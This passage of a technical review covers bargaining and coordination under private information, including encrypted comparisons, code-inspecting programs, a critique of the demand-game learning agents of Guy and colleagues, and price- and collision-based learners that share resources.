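| What the bargainers knew | Small-surplus items traded | All worthwhile items traded |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own values or costs | 57% | 76% |
| Also the total surplus, with separate offers only | 54% | 72% |
| Also the total surplus, with bundles allowed | 72% | 79% |
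| Everything | 81% | 82% |

For items with a surplus above 15, more information reduced trade. Bargainers traded 91 percent of these items when they knew only their own values or costs, 85 percent when they knew the total and could make bundles, and 79 percent when they knew everything. Bochet and colleagues attribute the decline to brinkmanship and conflicting ideas of fairness. A seller who might accept a gain of 8 without knowing the total may hold out for half or more after seeing that there are 25 points to share.

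The bargainers also used bundles less well than the theory assumes. They tended to start with offers on single items, and once they had traded an item, they no longer knew how much surplus remained in the others.

### Mediators and encrypted comparison

Parties often do not want to reveal their exact limits to each other, but they can tell a trusted mediator. If the buyer will pay at most 70 and the seller will accept at least 50, the mediator tells them only that there is room for agreement. Cryptography can replace the mediator. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed the problem of how two millionaires can learn which of them is richer without revealing their wealth, and solved it with an exchange of encrypted messages. A buyer's and a seller's computers could compare their limits in the same way.

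This comparison protects honest parties who fear exposure. They can leave at once if there is no room for agreement, and the seller never sees the buyer's 70. The protection is incomplete because a buyer who reported 70 learns from a "yes" that the seller would accept 70 or less. If the buyer could repeat the comparison with different numbers, seven answers would be enough to find any whole-number limit between 0 and 100. The parties therefore need a way to restrict the number of comparisons.

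A "yes" also leaves the price open. Suppose sellers' limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a buyer with a limit of 70 can make one final offer. Without a mediator, the buyer's best offer is 35. After a "yes", the buyer knows that the seller's limit is at most 70, but the best offer is still 35, because the mediator has ruled out only sellers who would have refused any offer the buyer was willing to make. Sellers with limits above 35 still refuse, so half of the bargains with room for agreement fail.

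The mediator could also set the price, say halfway between the reported limits, but then both parties have the same reason to shade their reports as they would sealed bids. Even when the reports do not set the price, a buyer can report 40 to find out whether the seller would accept 40, provided that a "no" doesn't end the talks. Encryption hides the numbers the parties enter but doesn't remove either reason to misreport them. Better rules can make honesty the best policy, but many of Parco and Murphy's students shaded their bids even when it was. And under Myerson and Satterthwaite's conditions, no mediator can secure every worthwhile deal.

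Encryption can, however, help guard against a dishonest mediator, which matters most when one of the parties runs the procedure. In one of Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's examples, a seller with two goods could earn the most by promising to charge some buyers 822 if her costs are of one type and 774 if they are of the other. Nobody else can see her costs, so she would always claim the type that allows her to charge 822. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes procedures whose rules stay hidden. The organiser first sends a message committing to a set of rules, and participants can later detect whether the organiser applied different ones. Under such a procedure, the seller would have to follow her own rules, but she could still lie about her costs.

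### Programs that inspect each other

Computer programs might be able to make disclosure conditional in a way that people can't. A person who reveals a limit first has to hope the other side will respond fairly. A program could read the other program's code and disclose its limit only if the other would disclose too and would not exploit what it learned.

Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton developed this idea for games where players can make such conditional commitments, and proved that under certain conditions the players can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator, despite starting with private information. For the bicycle, each program might contain the rule "If the other program follows this rule, prove my limit and trade halfway between the two limits; otherwise, refuse to trade." Two programs with this rule and limits of 70 and 50 would trade at 60. A program designed to obtain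 the buyer's limit and then ask for 70 would fail the inspection, so it would not receive the limit. This result is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which concerns limits that nobody can verify.

Whether a program will disclose its limit depends on what happens if it refuses. Suppose limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a program that won't disclose can fall back on the linear equilibrium of sealed bids. A buyer with a limit of 100 would gain 25 on average from disclosure but 28.1 from sealed bids, so it would refuse, as would any buyer with a limit above about 85. If refusing means no deal, every buyer prefers to disclose, but two programs that fail to recognise each other's rules will then miss every deal.

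Each program must also be able to read the other's rule without seeing its limit, and then verify that the limit the other discloses is true. If a person typed in the limit, reading the code cannot show whether they told the truth. Each program must run exactly the code it showed, and its owner must be unable to change the terms afterwards. A program that predicts the other by running it may wait forever while the other does the same. One remedy is to have each program skip the check and cooperate in a small share of cases, which eventually ends the loop. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that different programs may implement their commitments in incompatible ways.

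## Learning agents that minimise the amount left unclaimed

Even if two programs cannot read each other's code, each can learn from repeated bargaining how the other reacts to its demands, and adjust them without sending a message. Guy and colleagues built such agents for the demand game. They rewarded each agent partly for its own share and partly for bringing the sum of the two demands close to the total.

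The approach depends on repetition, because the agents learn from earlier rounds. It suits two teams that divide the same pool of machines every day, but not the buyer and seller of a single bicycle, who have no history to learn from. If the teams' requests clash, they lose one day's use of the machines, and each team sees what the other asks for the next day.

### From a known opponent to a learned one

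The work grew out of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. In *On Decentralized Implicit Negotiation in Modified Ultimatum Game*, Homolová, Zugarová and colleagues (2017) designed an agent for a variant of this game. They treated the game as a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice in which each action brings a reward and affects the situation the agent faces next. They called the result implicit negotiation because the players influence each other only through their moves.

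Guy and colleagues say that this earlier work assumed complete knowledge of how the opponent behaves, which is rarely available in practice. Such knowledge makes the problem much easier. Suppose a proposer dividing 10 units knows that the other player accepts an offer of 3 units 60 percent of the time and an offer of 4 units 90 percent of the time. Offering 3 earns the proposer 4.2 units on average (60 percent of 7) and offering 4 earns 5.4 (90 percent of 6), so 4 is the better offer. Without those percentages, the proposer has to estimate them from past rounds.

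The later study adds this estimation and switches to the demand game, in which part of the total can go unclaimed, unlike in an ordinary ultimatum game. Guy and colleagues first published the study in 2022 and posted it online again in 2024.

### How an agent chooses its demand

Each game lasts 60 rounds, with 10 Czech crowns to divide in each. The players know the total and the number of rounds. They demand whole numbers of crowns from 1 to 9 and see both demands afterwards. In every round, a learning agent goes through the same steps:

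1. It looks at the two demands from the previous round.
2. It estimates how likely the opponent is to make each possible demand after such a round.
3. It plans the next 10 rounds and makes the first demand in the plan.
4. It observes the opponent's demand and updates its estimates.

The agent keeps a count for each possible reaction and adds 1 each time it observes that reaction. The estimated probability of a reaction is its count divided by the sum of all the counts. The starting counts represent the agent's initial beliefs, in a form called a Dirichlet prior.

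Suppose all nine counts start at 1. In the rounds that came right after both players demanded 3, the opponent has demanded 5 three times and 4 once. The counts now add up to 13, so the agent estimates a probability of 4/13 (31 percent) for a demand of 5, 2/13 (15 percent) for a demand of 4, and 1/13 (8 percent) for each of the other seven demands.

The agent needs separate counts for each of the 81 possible pairs of previous demands. A 60-round game is too short for it to see a reaction to every pair, so it can learn much only if play soon settles on a few pairs.

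The agent plans backwards from the last of the 10 rounds, finding the best demand for that round after every possible pair of previous demands. It then does the same for each earlier round, back to the current one, adding the reward it can expect later from the pair of demands that the round would produce. After the current round, it plans again with its updated counts.

A clash can be worthwhile for an agent that plans ahead. Suppose the opponent will demand 5 as long as the agent does, but will drop to 3 for good after a single clash between 7 and 5. Over 10 rounds, the agent earns 50 by always demanding 5, and 63 by always demanding 7, since it gets nothing in the first round and 7 in each of the other nine. An agent that cares only about its own share therefore demands 7, even though the pair then earns 90 in total instead of 100.

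### What the reward pays for

Guy and colleagues try to discourage such fights through the reward. If the agent demands a, its opponent demands b and the total is q, the reward is

own share × (1 − ω) − ω × |q − (a + b)|.

The agent's own share is a if the demands fit within the total and 0 if they exceed it. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap between the demands and the total counts, not its direction. The designer chooses a weight ω from 0 to 1 for each agent. At 0 only the agent's own share counts, and at 1 only the gap does.

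Suppose the total is 10 and the agent knows that its opponent will demand 4. The table gives the reward for several demands.

| Agent's demand | ω = 0 | ω = 0.5 | ω = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 9 | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |

For demands up to 6, each extra unit adds 1 to the reward whatever the value of ω, because it adds 1 − ω through the agent's share and ω by reducing the amount left unclaimed. At 6, which is q − b, the reward is (1 − ω)(q − b). If the agent demands more, it loses this whole amount, plus ω for each unit by which the combined demands exceed the total.

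The best reply to a known demand is therefore q − b, whatever the weight. The weight affects how much the agent values one full division compared with another. With ω at 0.5, a division that gives the agent 6 is worth 3 and one that gives it 2 is worth 1. With ω at 1, both are worth 0, so the agent is indifferent to how the full amount is divided.

A high weight ω discourages fights. In the example where the opponent gives way after one clash, an agent that demands 7 loses 2ω in the first round and gains 63(1 − ω) afterwards, while an agent that demands 5 throughout gains 50(1 − ω). Fighting is better only if ω is below about 0.87.

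An agent with a high weight is also easier to exploit. Suppose two agents have repeated a division of 9 and 1 so often that each is nearly certain what the other will demand. The agent receiving 1 does not know how its opponent would react to a different demand, so it treats every reaction as equally likely. If its weight is 0, it expects about 2.8 per round after changing its demand, which makes the change worthwhile despite the clash. If its weight is 0.5, it expects a reward of only about 0.3 per round from changing, because most pairs of demands would not add up to the total. It therefore keeps the present division, which gives it a reward of 0.5.

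### The price of treating a clash as a small gap

The reward measures a clash by how far the demands exceed the total. With 10 units to divide, demands of 6 and 5 have a gap of 1, and so do demands of 5 and 4, but the agents lose all 10 units in the first case and only one in the second. When ω is low, the loss of the agent's own share helps the reward separate the two mistakes to some extent, but when ω is high the reward barely distinguishes between them.

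This matters when the opponent's demand is uncertain. Suppose the opponent demands 5 in 40 percent of rounds, 4 or 6 in 24 percent each, and 3 or 7 in about 5 percent each, with other demands very rare. An agent that looks only one round ahead has two sensible options:

| Agent's demand | Chance that the demands fit | Agent's average share | Average gap | Joint earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94% | 3.77 | 1.13 | 8.35 |
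| 5 | 70% | 3.50 | 0.73 | 6.63 |

An agent rewarded only for its own share demands 4. Once ω exceeds about 0.40, the reduction in the average gap outweighs the loss in average share, and the agent demands 5. The pair then clashes five times as often and earns a fifth less. In this case, the part of the reward meant to encourage cooperation makes both players worse off.

Guy and colleagues also give a rewritten version of the reward that does not follow from the original. When the demands fit, both versions give a − ω(q − b). When they clash, the original gives −ω(a + b − q), but the rewritten version gives −ω(q − b). For demands of 7 and 4, with q at 10 and ω at 0.5, the rewards are −0.5 and −3. Counting the agent's failed demand as 0 when measuring the gap would produce the rewritten version.

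The two versions would produce different agents. In the rewritten one, the agent loses ω(q − b) whether or not the demands fit, and its action in the current round cannot change that amount. The weight therefore has no effect on an agent that looks one round ahead, and the agent in the last table would always demand 4. Over several rounds, the weight makes the agent favour actions that lead its opponent to demand more later. The description of the tests refers to the original version, but readers cannot tell from the equations alone which version the program used.

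### Five tests

The first two tests use an opponent that neither plans nor learns. Guy and colleagues based its rules on experiments with people. If the two players' last demands left money unclaimed, the opponent scales its demand up so that the same proportions would use the whole total. After demands of 3 and 3, for example, it aims for 5. If the demands exceeded the total and it had asked for more than 5, it scales its demand down in the same way. If it had asked for 5 or less, it aims for the same amount again, since the other player must have asked for more than 5. Its actual demand varies randomly around this target, typically by about 1.

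The tests then change what the players know and whether they learn:

- In Test 1, a planning agent faces this rule-based opponent. The agent knows the form of the opponent's rules but believes that its demands vary three times as much as they do, and it never corrects this belief.
- In Test 2, the agent begins with no knowledge of the opponent and learns from its demands.
- In Test 3, two planning agents face each other. Neither learns, and each treats all of the other's possible demands as equally likely.
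- In Test 4, both agents start with the same lack of knowledge but learn during the game.
- In Test 5, the two learning agents have first gathered data on each other in 30 practice rounds.

Each planning agent played with 11 different weights. The success rate is the share of rounds in which the demands fit. The last three columns are derived from the published averages and add up to the 10 crowns available in a round.

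| Test | Mean success rate | Lowest and highest | Lost to clashes | Left unclaimed | Earned by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.5% | 28–95% | 4.85 | 0.62 | 4.53 |
| 2 | 66.4% | 62–75% | 3.36 | 0.55 | 6.09 |
| 3 | 76.6% | 67–100% | 2.34 | 0.35 | 7.30 |
| 4 | 92.2% | 52–100% | 0.78 | 0.31 | 8.91 |
| 5 | 97.5% | 52–100% | 0.25 | 0.33 | 9.42 |

The method is designed to minimise the unclaimed amount, but nearly all of the improvement comes from avoiding clashes. Between Test 1 and Test 5, the average loss from clashes falls by 4.60 crowns per round, while the unclaimed amount falls by 0.29.

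Tests 3 and 4 differ only in learning, so comparing them gives the clearest evidence that learning helps. Learning raised the average success rate by about 16 percentage points, with most of the gain at weights of 0.5 or less. But it also lowered the worst success rate from 67 to 52 percent, and the practice rounds in Test 5 did not raise it. With some combinations of weights, two learning agents therefore clashed in almost half of their rounds.

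The step from Test 2 to Test 3 is harder to interpret because it both replaces the opponent and removes learning. The success rate may be higher simply because the agent no longer faces an opponent whose demands vary at random. Against that opponent, even an agent that knew the target exactly and always demanded the rest would clash in about 30 percent of rounds.

### When adapting helps the other side

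In Test 1, the planning agent earned 131 crowns on average over the 60 rounds and its rule-based opponent earned 142. Guy and colleagues explain that the agent tried to cooperate using a wrong model of its opponent, while the opponent did not try to cooperate. More of the benefit therefore went to the opponent. In Test 2, with learning, the agent earned 181 crowns and the opponent 185, so learning helped both and narrowed the gap from 11 crowns to 4.

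Under the opponent's rules, a cautious agent can lose ground by leading the opponent to aim higher. Suppose the agent demands 4 and the opponent 5. One crown is left unclaimed, so the opponent next aims for about 5.6. If it then demands 6 and the agent demands 4 again, the demands fit exactly and the opponent aims for 6 again. If it happens to demand 7, the demands clash, but it lowers its target only to about 6.4, which is still above where it began.

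The effect of the weight in this test is unclear. Guy and colleagues conclude that higher weights raised both players' profits, but they also report that the agent's profit and the success rate were lowest at a weight of 0.5 and highest at 1.

Chance may account for part of this pattern. All four average profits in Tests 1 and 2 are whole numbers divided by 11, which suggests that the study ran only one game for each weight. In a game of 60 rounds, luck typically moves the success rate by about 6 percentage points. The range of 62 to 75 percent in Test 2 is no wider than one would expect if the weight had no effect. The range of 28 to 95 percent in Test 1 is much too wide to be explained by chance, but one game per weight gives little evidence of exactly which weights are best and worst.

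### What the averages hide

The results for Test 3 contain a more obvious error. They list the pair's lowest total profit as 504 crowns, which is higher than the mean of 438. The correct figure may be 358, because each player's lowest profit was 179, and in the other four tests the lowest total equals the sum of the two players' lowest profits.

The mean success rate in this test, 76.6 percent, also doesn't match the rate of any actual pair of agents. Guy and colleagues report that the agents agreed in every round when both weights were at least 0.5. If the weights ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, this covers 36 of the 121 combinations, and the other 85 must have averaged two thirds to produce the overall mean. Two thirds is also the lowest rate reported, so every pair seems to have agreed either always or in exactly two thirds of rounds. A study with more weights below 0.5 would have reported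 a lower mean for the same agents.

It is also hard to see why the pairs with lower weights failed. An agent that thinks all demands from 1 to 9 are equally likely does best by demanding 5, which gives it both the highest average share and the smallest average gap. This holds at every weight and under both versions of the reward, so two such agents should each demand 5 in every round and never clash. Either the program must have differed from the printed model, or the description of the test must leave something out. In both cases, the gain from learning in Test 4 is measured against agents whose failures the equations do not explain.

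The best result in Test 3 matches this reasoning. Each player earned at most 298 crowns, the total from one round at the preset starting demand of 3 and 59 rounds at 5.

Guy and colleagues say that their method raised a player's average profit by more than 50 percent compared with the rule-based player, and by about 65 percent with practice rounds. They did not test two rule-based players against each other, but a rough estimate from the published rules is that two such players would agree in about 60 percent of rounds and earn about 165 crowns each. The learning agents averaged 267 crowns without practice rounds and 282 with them, so the claim looks about right.

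The agents' results look less impressive beside those of two programs that always demand 5, which would earn 300 crowns each without learning, planning or a special reward. The players in these tests have identical roles and know the total, so they can split it equally from the start. Testing the agents where an equal split cannot work would be more informative. This was the case in about a quarter of Anbarci and Feltovich's pairs, where one student had a fallback worth more than half of the money.

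Learning agents can also settle on unequal divisions, since any full division is an equilibrium of the demand game. In Test 5, one agent earned 328 crowns in at least one game, which left no more than 272 for the other. The starting counts and the first few rounds can determine who gets more, because an agent that treats its estimates as correct when planning has no reason to try a demand to see how its opponent would respond.

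### What happens when the players have limits

Guy and colleagues describe the problem as bargaining with incomplete information, but neither player in their game has a private limit. Any positive share is better than nothing, and both players know the total, so there is always a split both could accept. They do not know each other's weight or habits, however. The agents learn only how the opponent tends to react, and Guy and colleagues leave estimating the weight to future work.

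With private limits, the same reward could lead the agents into harmful deals. Suppose A needs 6 of the 10 units and B needs 5, so no division meets both needs. The reward penalises demands of 6 and 5 because they exceed the total by 1. It favours 5 and 5, which gives A too little, or 6 and 4, which gives B too little. The tests would count either division as a success.

One possible repair is to reward the agent for its gain over its limit instead of its whole share, but this is not enough when the weight ω on the gap penalty is high. If B demands 5, A can demand 5 and lose 1 compared with no deal, for a reward of −(1 − ω), or demand 6 and clash, for a reward of −ω. A prefers the loss-making deal whenever ω is above 1/2, because the penalty for the gap then outweighs its own loss.

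A designer could instead forbid each agent from demanding less than its limit. A and B would then clash in all 60 rounds, which is the right result, although the success rate would be 0. Neither agent could tell from the clashes whether agreement was impossible or the other was demanding more than it needed. They would also have no reason to stop bargaining and look for another partner.

Guy and colleagues say that their method fully preserves privacy because the players exchange no private data or models. This avoids direct disclosure, but each agent sees the other's demands and uses them to build a detailed record of how the other behaves. If an agent with a limit of 5 never demanded less than 5, its opponent could learn within a few dozen rounds not to expect a lower demand.

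However, the opponent could not be sure that 5 was the limit, and this uncertainty brings back the incentive to exaggerate. A learning agent facing a player that always demands 7 learns to predict 7 and does best to demand 3, whatever its weight. The agent's counts would be the same whether that player needed 7 or only 2. A player that needs only 2 can therefore get 7 by behaving exactly like one that needs 7, much as Abreu and Gul's flexible players imitate stubborn ones.

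Both players in all of these games were programs, including the opponent modelled on people. A person who noticed that the agent gave way to firm demands might stop following the rules assumed in the tests and hold out for more.

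## Other ways learners coordinate without seeing each other's constraints

Guy and colleagues built agents that see the other player's demand after every round. Many learners see less. A program that shares a pool of machines, for example, may observe only its own payoff or whether its request succeeded. Other programs respond to a price or to a series of offers. Agents can reach a workable division in any of these ways without stating their limits, but a selfish agent can usually exploit the others.

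### Targets that fall until they are met

A learner needs no information about the others if it only compares its own payoff with a target. Stimpson and Goodrich, in *Nash Equilibrium or Nash Bargaining*, tested agents that do two things after each round:

- If the latest payoff meets the target, the agent repeats its action. Otherwise it picks an action at random.
- It moves its target slightly towards the latest payoff. With a weight of 0.99 on the old target, a target of 2 and a payoff of 1 give a new target of 1.99.

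In their game, each agent decides how many of its units to contribute to a group goal and how many to keep. Keeping everything is always best for the individual, but all the agents are better off if everyone contributes. In one version, two agents have 10 units each. They earn 1 each if both contribute everything and 0 each if both keep everything. If one contributes everything and the other keeps everything, the contributor loses 0.25 and the other earns 1.25.

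The agents start with targets between 1.5 and 2, which no outcome can meet, so they act at random while their targets fall. After a while, an agent can meet its target by exploiting the other. This rarely lasts, because the exploited agent is dissatisfied and keeps changing its action. The first outcome to satisfy both is usually full contribution, and they then repeat it.

Two such agents came close to full cooperation on average, even with 20 units each. By contrast, agents using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, usually ended up contributing nothing. The falling targets worked less well in larger groups. With around ten agents, average payoffs approached 0.5, the same as random choices would earn.

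Cooperation is most likely when the targets start high, are similar and fall slowly. Slow updating also protects a learner from agents that never contribute. The learner's best response to them is to contribute nothing, and for a limited period only that action meets its falling target. With 10 units and a weight of 0.99, Stimpson and Goodrich's formula puts the probability that the learner finds this action at no less than about 60 percent. A weight of 0.999 raises that minimum above 99.9 percent, but learning takes about ten times as long.

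In a demand game, the same rule can reward stubborn players. Suppose two learners divide 10 units, with starting targets of 9 and 6. While they demand at random, both targets fall towards the same average payoff, so the first learner's target stays higher. They are likely to settle near 6 and 4, so each learner has a reason to start with a higher target. A player that always demands 7 from such a learner does better still, because the learner's target falls until a share of 3 is enough to satisfy it.

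A learner with a private limit could refuse to let its target fall below that limit. But if no agreement could satisfy every learner's limit, the learners would then keep making random demands forever.

### Collisions as the only signal

Some resources cannot be divided. Suppose two teams want the same machine, only one can use it each day, and neither gets any work done if both try. Cigler and Faltings (2013), in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, studied this problem for devices that share radio channels. A device that collides with another gives up its channel with a fixed probability. A device without a channel checks one at random and takes it if free. Once a device is alone on a channel, it stays there.

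If each team gives up with probability 1/2 after a collision, the two teams waste 2.5 days on average before one has the machine to itself. The expected time grows only logarithmically with the number of agents competing for one machine.

One team then keeps the machine forever, which is efficient but unfair. Cigler and Faltings solve this by having the agents learn a separate arrangement for each value of some signal that all of them can see, such as the day of the week. With seven weekdays, the chance that one team wins every day is only 1 in 64. For N agents, C machines and K signal values, they measure fairness by

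CK/(CK + N − C),

which is 1 when everyone gets the same. With ten agents and one machine, fairness is 0.53 for 10 signal values and 0.92 for 100. More values make the result fairer, but the agents take longer to learn because they have to settle each value separately.

These guarantees assume that the agents follow the rule. A selfish agent can refuse to ever give up, and the others then do best to let it have the machine. In *Symmetric Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Resource Allocation*, Cigler and Faltings (2014) therefore looked for rules that selfish agents would have no reason to break. The simplest lets the first agent to use a machine alone keep it. When there are few machines, however, the agents compete so hard to own one that each expects to gain nothing, much as in a war of attrition. Making agents pay for each use reduces this conflict because it makes permanent ownership less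 valuable.

Another solution is to limit how often each agent can use a machine. In *Courtesy as a Means to Coordinate* (Danassis and Faltings, 2019), a monitor records successful uses and punishes any agent that exceeds a quota. An agent then gains almost nothing by refusing to give way. The monitor doesn't need to know anyone's plans or preferences, but someone has to be able to enforce the punishment.

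In all of these models, an agent gets the same benefit from any machine. In *Near-Optimal Privacy-Preserving Learning for Max-Min Fair Multi-Agent Bandits*, Leshem (2023) considers machines that differ in value, and each agent has to learn those values by using the machines. The aim is a max-min fair allocation, which makes the worst-off agent's expected payoff as high as possible.

For example, suppose machine 1 is worth 6 to A and 8 to B, and machine 2 is worth 5 to A and 2 to B. The agents test whether each can get a machine worth at least some threshold. At a threshold of 4, A accepts either machine but B accepts only machine 1. If A has machine 1 and B tries to use it, they collide. A then raises its internal price for machine 1 and moves to machine 2. Both are now satisfied, so the agents try a higher threshold. At 6, both accept only machine 1, so one of them is left without a machine.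 That agent then tries every machine in turn, and everyone learns from the resulting collisions that the threshold is too high. By narrowing the range, the agents find that the best threshold is 5, with A on machine 2 and B on machine 1.

The agents do not tell each other their values. Leshem proves that the worst-off agent's total shortfall from the best allocation grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round falls towards zero. The bound grows with the cube of the number of agents, whereas the bounds for earlier methods grew exponentially.

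The proof assumes bounded payoffs and agents that follow an agreed procedure. An agent that departs from that procedure can do considerable harm. If A acts as if machine 2 were worth only 1 to it, the best threshold appears to be 2, with A on machine 1 and B on machine 2, and as a result A gains 1 and B loses 6.

Agents can coordinate even without a collision signal if they know how a resource is shared. *Distributed learning in congested environments with partial information* (Leshem, Krishnamurthy and Boyarski, 2024) studies a setting in which agents using the same machine split its capacity equally. An agent that would get 12 alone can infer from a payoff of about 4 that three agents are using the machine.

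Each agent is either content or discontented. A discontented agent tries machines at random and is much more likely to become content when its payoff is high. With one setting of the rule, an agent becomes content with 10 percent probability if its payoff is 1 below the highest possible, but only 1 percent if it is 2 below. A content agent usually stays with its machine, though a change in its payoff can make it discontented again. The group eventually spends most of its time in the allocation with the highest total payoff, and each agent then keeps the machine it used most often.

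The total loss grows roughly with the cube of the logarithm of the number of rounds. But this method maximises the total reward, so it may leave one agent with very little. It also relies on the agents' cooperation, since an agent content only with its favourite machine could keep disturbing the others until it got it.

### A price on the shared resource

With a divisible resource, agents can respond to a price that rises when they together ask for too much. Suppose A and B share 10 units. A would ideally use 8 and B 6, and each further unit is worth 1 less than the last. At a price of λ per unit, A therefore asks for 8 − λ and B for 6 − λ. After each round, the price rises by a quarter of the excess demand.

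| Round | Price | A asks for | B asks for | Excess demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 6.25 | 4.25 | 0.5 |
| In the end | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

At a price of 2, one more unit is worth the same to both agents, so no other division has a higher total value. The step size matters because if the price rose by the full excess, it would jump between 0 and 4 forever.

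The agents never state their ideal amounts, but at a price of 0 an honest agent's request reveals it exactly.

Calliess and Gordon (2008), in *No-Regret Learning and a Mechanism for Distributed Multiagent Planning*, coordinate agents with private costs and constraints by adding a price-setting agent for each resource. This agent earns more by raising the price when the others overuse the resource. Every agent uses a no-regret learning method, which means that in the long run it does at least as well on average as the best fixed plan in hindsight. Calliess and Gordon prove that the agents' average plan then approaches the one with the lowest total cost. In one version, the agents simulate many rounds before acting and then carry out their average plan, so their early mistakes happen only in simulation.

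The proof requires that agents can adjust their use continuously and that overuse is possible but costly. It would not cover two identical teams that each need exactly 6 of the 10 machines or none. Both teams ask for 6 at a low price and neither asks for any at a high price, so no price leads just one of them to go ahead.

Selfish agents also have reason to misstate their demand. If the price is only a signal that nobody pays, B can claim an ideal amount of 8 and ask for 8 − λ. The price then settles at 3, and B gets 5 units instead of 4. If B claims an ideal of 10, it gets the 6 units it really wants. A can exaggerate too, but no pair of claims satisfies both, because together they want 14 units.

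In Calliess and Gordon's procedure, agents pay for what they use, and the price-setting agents pass a fee back to them. In this example, if each agent gets back half the price of the full 10 units, A makes a net payment of 2 to B. The table shows B's best claim under three arrangements when A is honest. B's gain is the amount that lying adds to its payoff.

| Arrangement | B's best claim | B's units | B's gain | Total value of the units |
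|---|---|---|---|---|
| B tells the truth | 6 | 4 | none | 46 |
| Nobody pays | 10 | 6 | 2 | 42 |
| Agents pay an outsider | 3.33 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 44.2 |
| Agents pay and get half each back | 6.67 | 4.33 | 0.17 | 45.9 |

When the money goes to an outsider, B understates its demand to keep the price down. When the money is returned to the agents in equal shares, B is in effect selling A one of its 5 units, and like any seller it exaggerates what the unit is worth to it. The incentive to misreport is small here but doesn't disappear. No-regret learning ignores it, because it compares plans at the prices that actually occurred without considering how a different plan would have changed them.

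Prices can fail for other reasons when agents learn over many steps in a changing environment. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, study agents that must together keep a quantity, such as pollution, below a ceiling. The right penalty on that quantity leads a single learner to the best behaviour that respects the ceiling, but this is not guaranteed with several learners.

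Jordan and colleagues therefore let each agent improve its own result in small steps while the cost is acceptable, and reduce the cost when it is too high. They prove that, under certain conditions, the agents approach a state in which none can gain much without breaking the ceiling. Each agent sees only its own actions and payoffs, the cost and the state of the environment, but all agents face the same ceiling and the same measure of cost. They leave the harder case, in which costs differ between agents, to future work. The method also applies only to games in which one common function tracks how each agent's payoff changes when only that agent changes its behaviour.

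### Guessing the other side's limit from its offers

In ordinary haggling, each side's offers are clues to its limit. Zeng and Sycara (1998), in *Bayesian learning in negotiation*, describe a buyer's program that thinks a supplier's limit is either $90 or $100, with equal chances. The program assumes that suppliers usually ask for about 17 percent more than their limit. It therefore expects a supplier with a limit of $100 to ask $117 with a probability of 30 percent, and a supplier with a limit of $90 to do so with a probability of 5 percent. If the supplier asks $117, the chance that the limit is $100 becomes

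(0.5 × 0.30)/(0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 85.7 percent.

The program offers its average estimate of the limit, so its offer rises from $95 to $98.57.

Zeng and Sycara then simulated 500 bargains in which agreement was always possible. They scored each deal by multiplying the two parties' shares of the surplus, so an equal split earns the maximum score of 0.25.

| Who learns | Average score | Offers exchanged |
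|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.22 | 24 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 34 |
| Only the buyer | 0.15 | 28 |

The buyer and supplier reached quicker and more even deals when both learned. When only the buyer learned, it did better at the supplier's expense. Because the price doesn't change the total surplus, the score mainly measures how evenly the two sides divide it.

None of these programs tried to mislead the other, although the example shows how easily one could. A supplier with a limit of $90 would normally ask about $105. If the buyer's program treats that price as equally strong evidence for a limit of $90, it offers $91.43. If the supplier asks $117 instead, the offer rises to $98.57. A supplier whose limit is $100 would refuse that, so in this example the higher offer succeeds only with a supplier that bluffed.

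A buyer that expects bluffing can protect itself by giving the asking price less weight. If suppliers with limits of $90 and $100 are equally likely to ask $117, the buyer can't use that price to tell them apart. Its offer should then stay at $95, and it gains no advantage by learning from the price.

When a deal covers several issues, an agent can also estimate which ones matter most to the other side. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a negotiating program that does this by counting how often different terms appear in the other side's bids. But a good estimate helps only if the agent acts on it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), language-model negotiators often identified what the other side wanted, yet the final price depended mainly on the first price anyone proposed.

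Such estimates are valuable enough that an agent might negotiate just to collect them. *Curiosity-Aware Bargaining* (Buron, 2016) calls these agents curious and considers restricting them, for example by limiting the number of proposals. Another possible restriction is to ban leaving without a deal, but this would be dangerous for an honest party whenever no deal was acceptable to both sides.

An agent can learn about another's preferences even from plain yes or no answers. In *Sequential Resource Trading Using Comparison-Based Gradient Estimation* (Murthy, Karabag and Topcu, 2024), one agent repeatedly proposes small exchanges of several goods, and the other accepts any that benefit it. Suppose the second agent won't trade a cup of milk for one cup of coffee but will trade it for two. A cup of milk must then be worth between one and two cups of coffee to it. With more goods, the first agent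 tracks all the directions in which the other's preferences might point and chooses offers so that each refusal rules out about half of them.

Every accepted exchange benefits both agents. After enough refusals in a row, the method rules out any exchange that would help both by more than a small amount. Murthy and colleagues found that the method produced larger joint gains with fewer offers than random proposals or gradual concessions.

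This conclusion depends on the second agent accepting every offer that benefits it. Suppose it would give up a cup of milk for as little as 1.2 cups of coffee, and the first agent would give up to 1.8. The second agent can shade by refusing offers that would benefit it. If it refuses everything below 1.7, it gets better terms. If it holds out for 2, the first agent wrongly concludes that no exchange is possible, and they miss an agreement.

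### Customary divisions

People who never meet the same partner twice can still learn from what others have done. The economist Peyton Young modelled this in 1993 with two large groups whose members meet in random pairs to play the demand game. Each player looks at a sample of past demands and usually makes the best reply to them, but occasionally makes a mistake. In time, the groups settle on a customary division, which lasts until enough mistakes coincide.

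Some customs are easier to upset than others. Suppose a player normally gets x units, but a share q of the opponents in the sample asked for one unit too many. The player would earn (1 − q)x on average by still demanding x, and x − 1 for certain by demanding one unit less. Giving way is therefore better once q exceeds 1/x.

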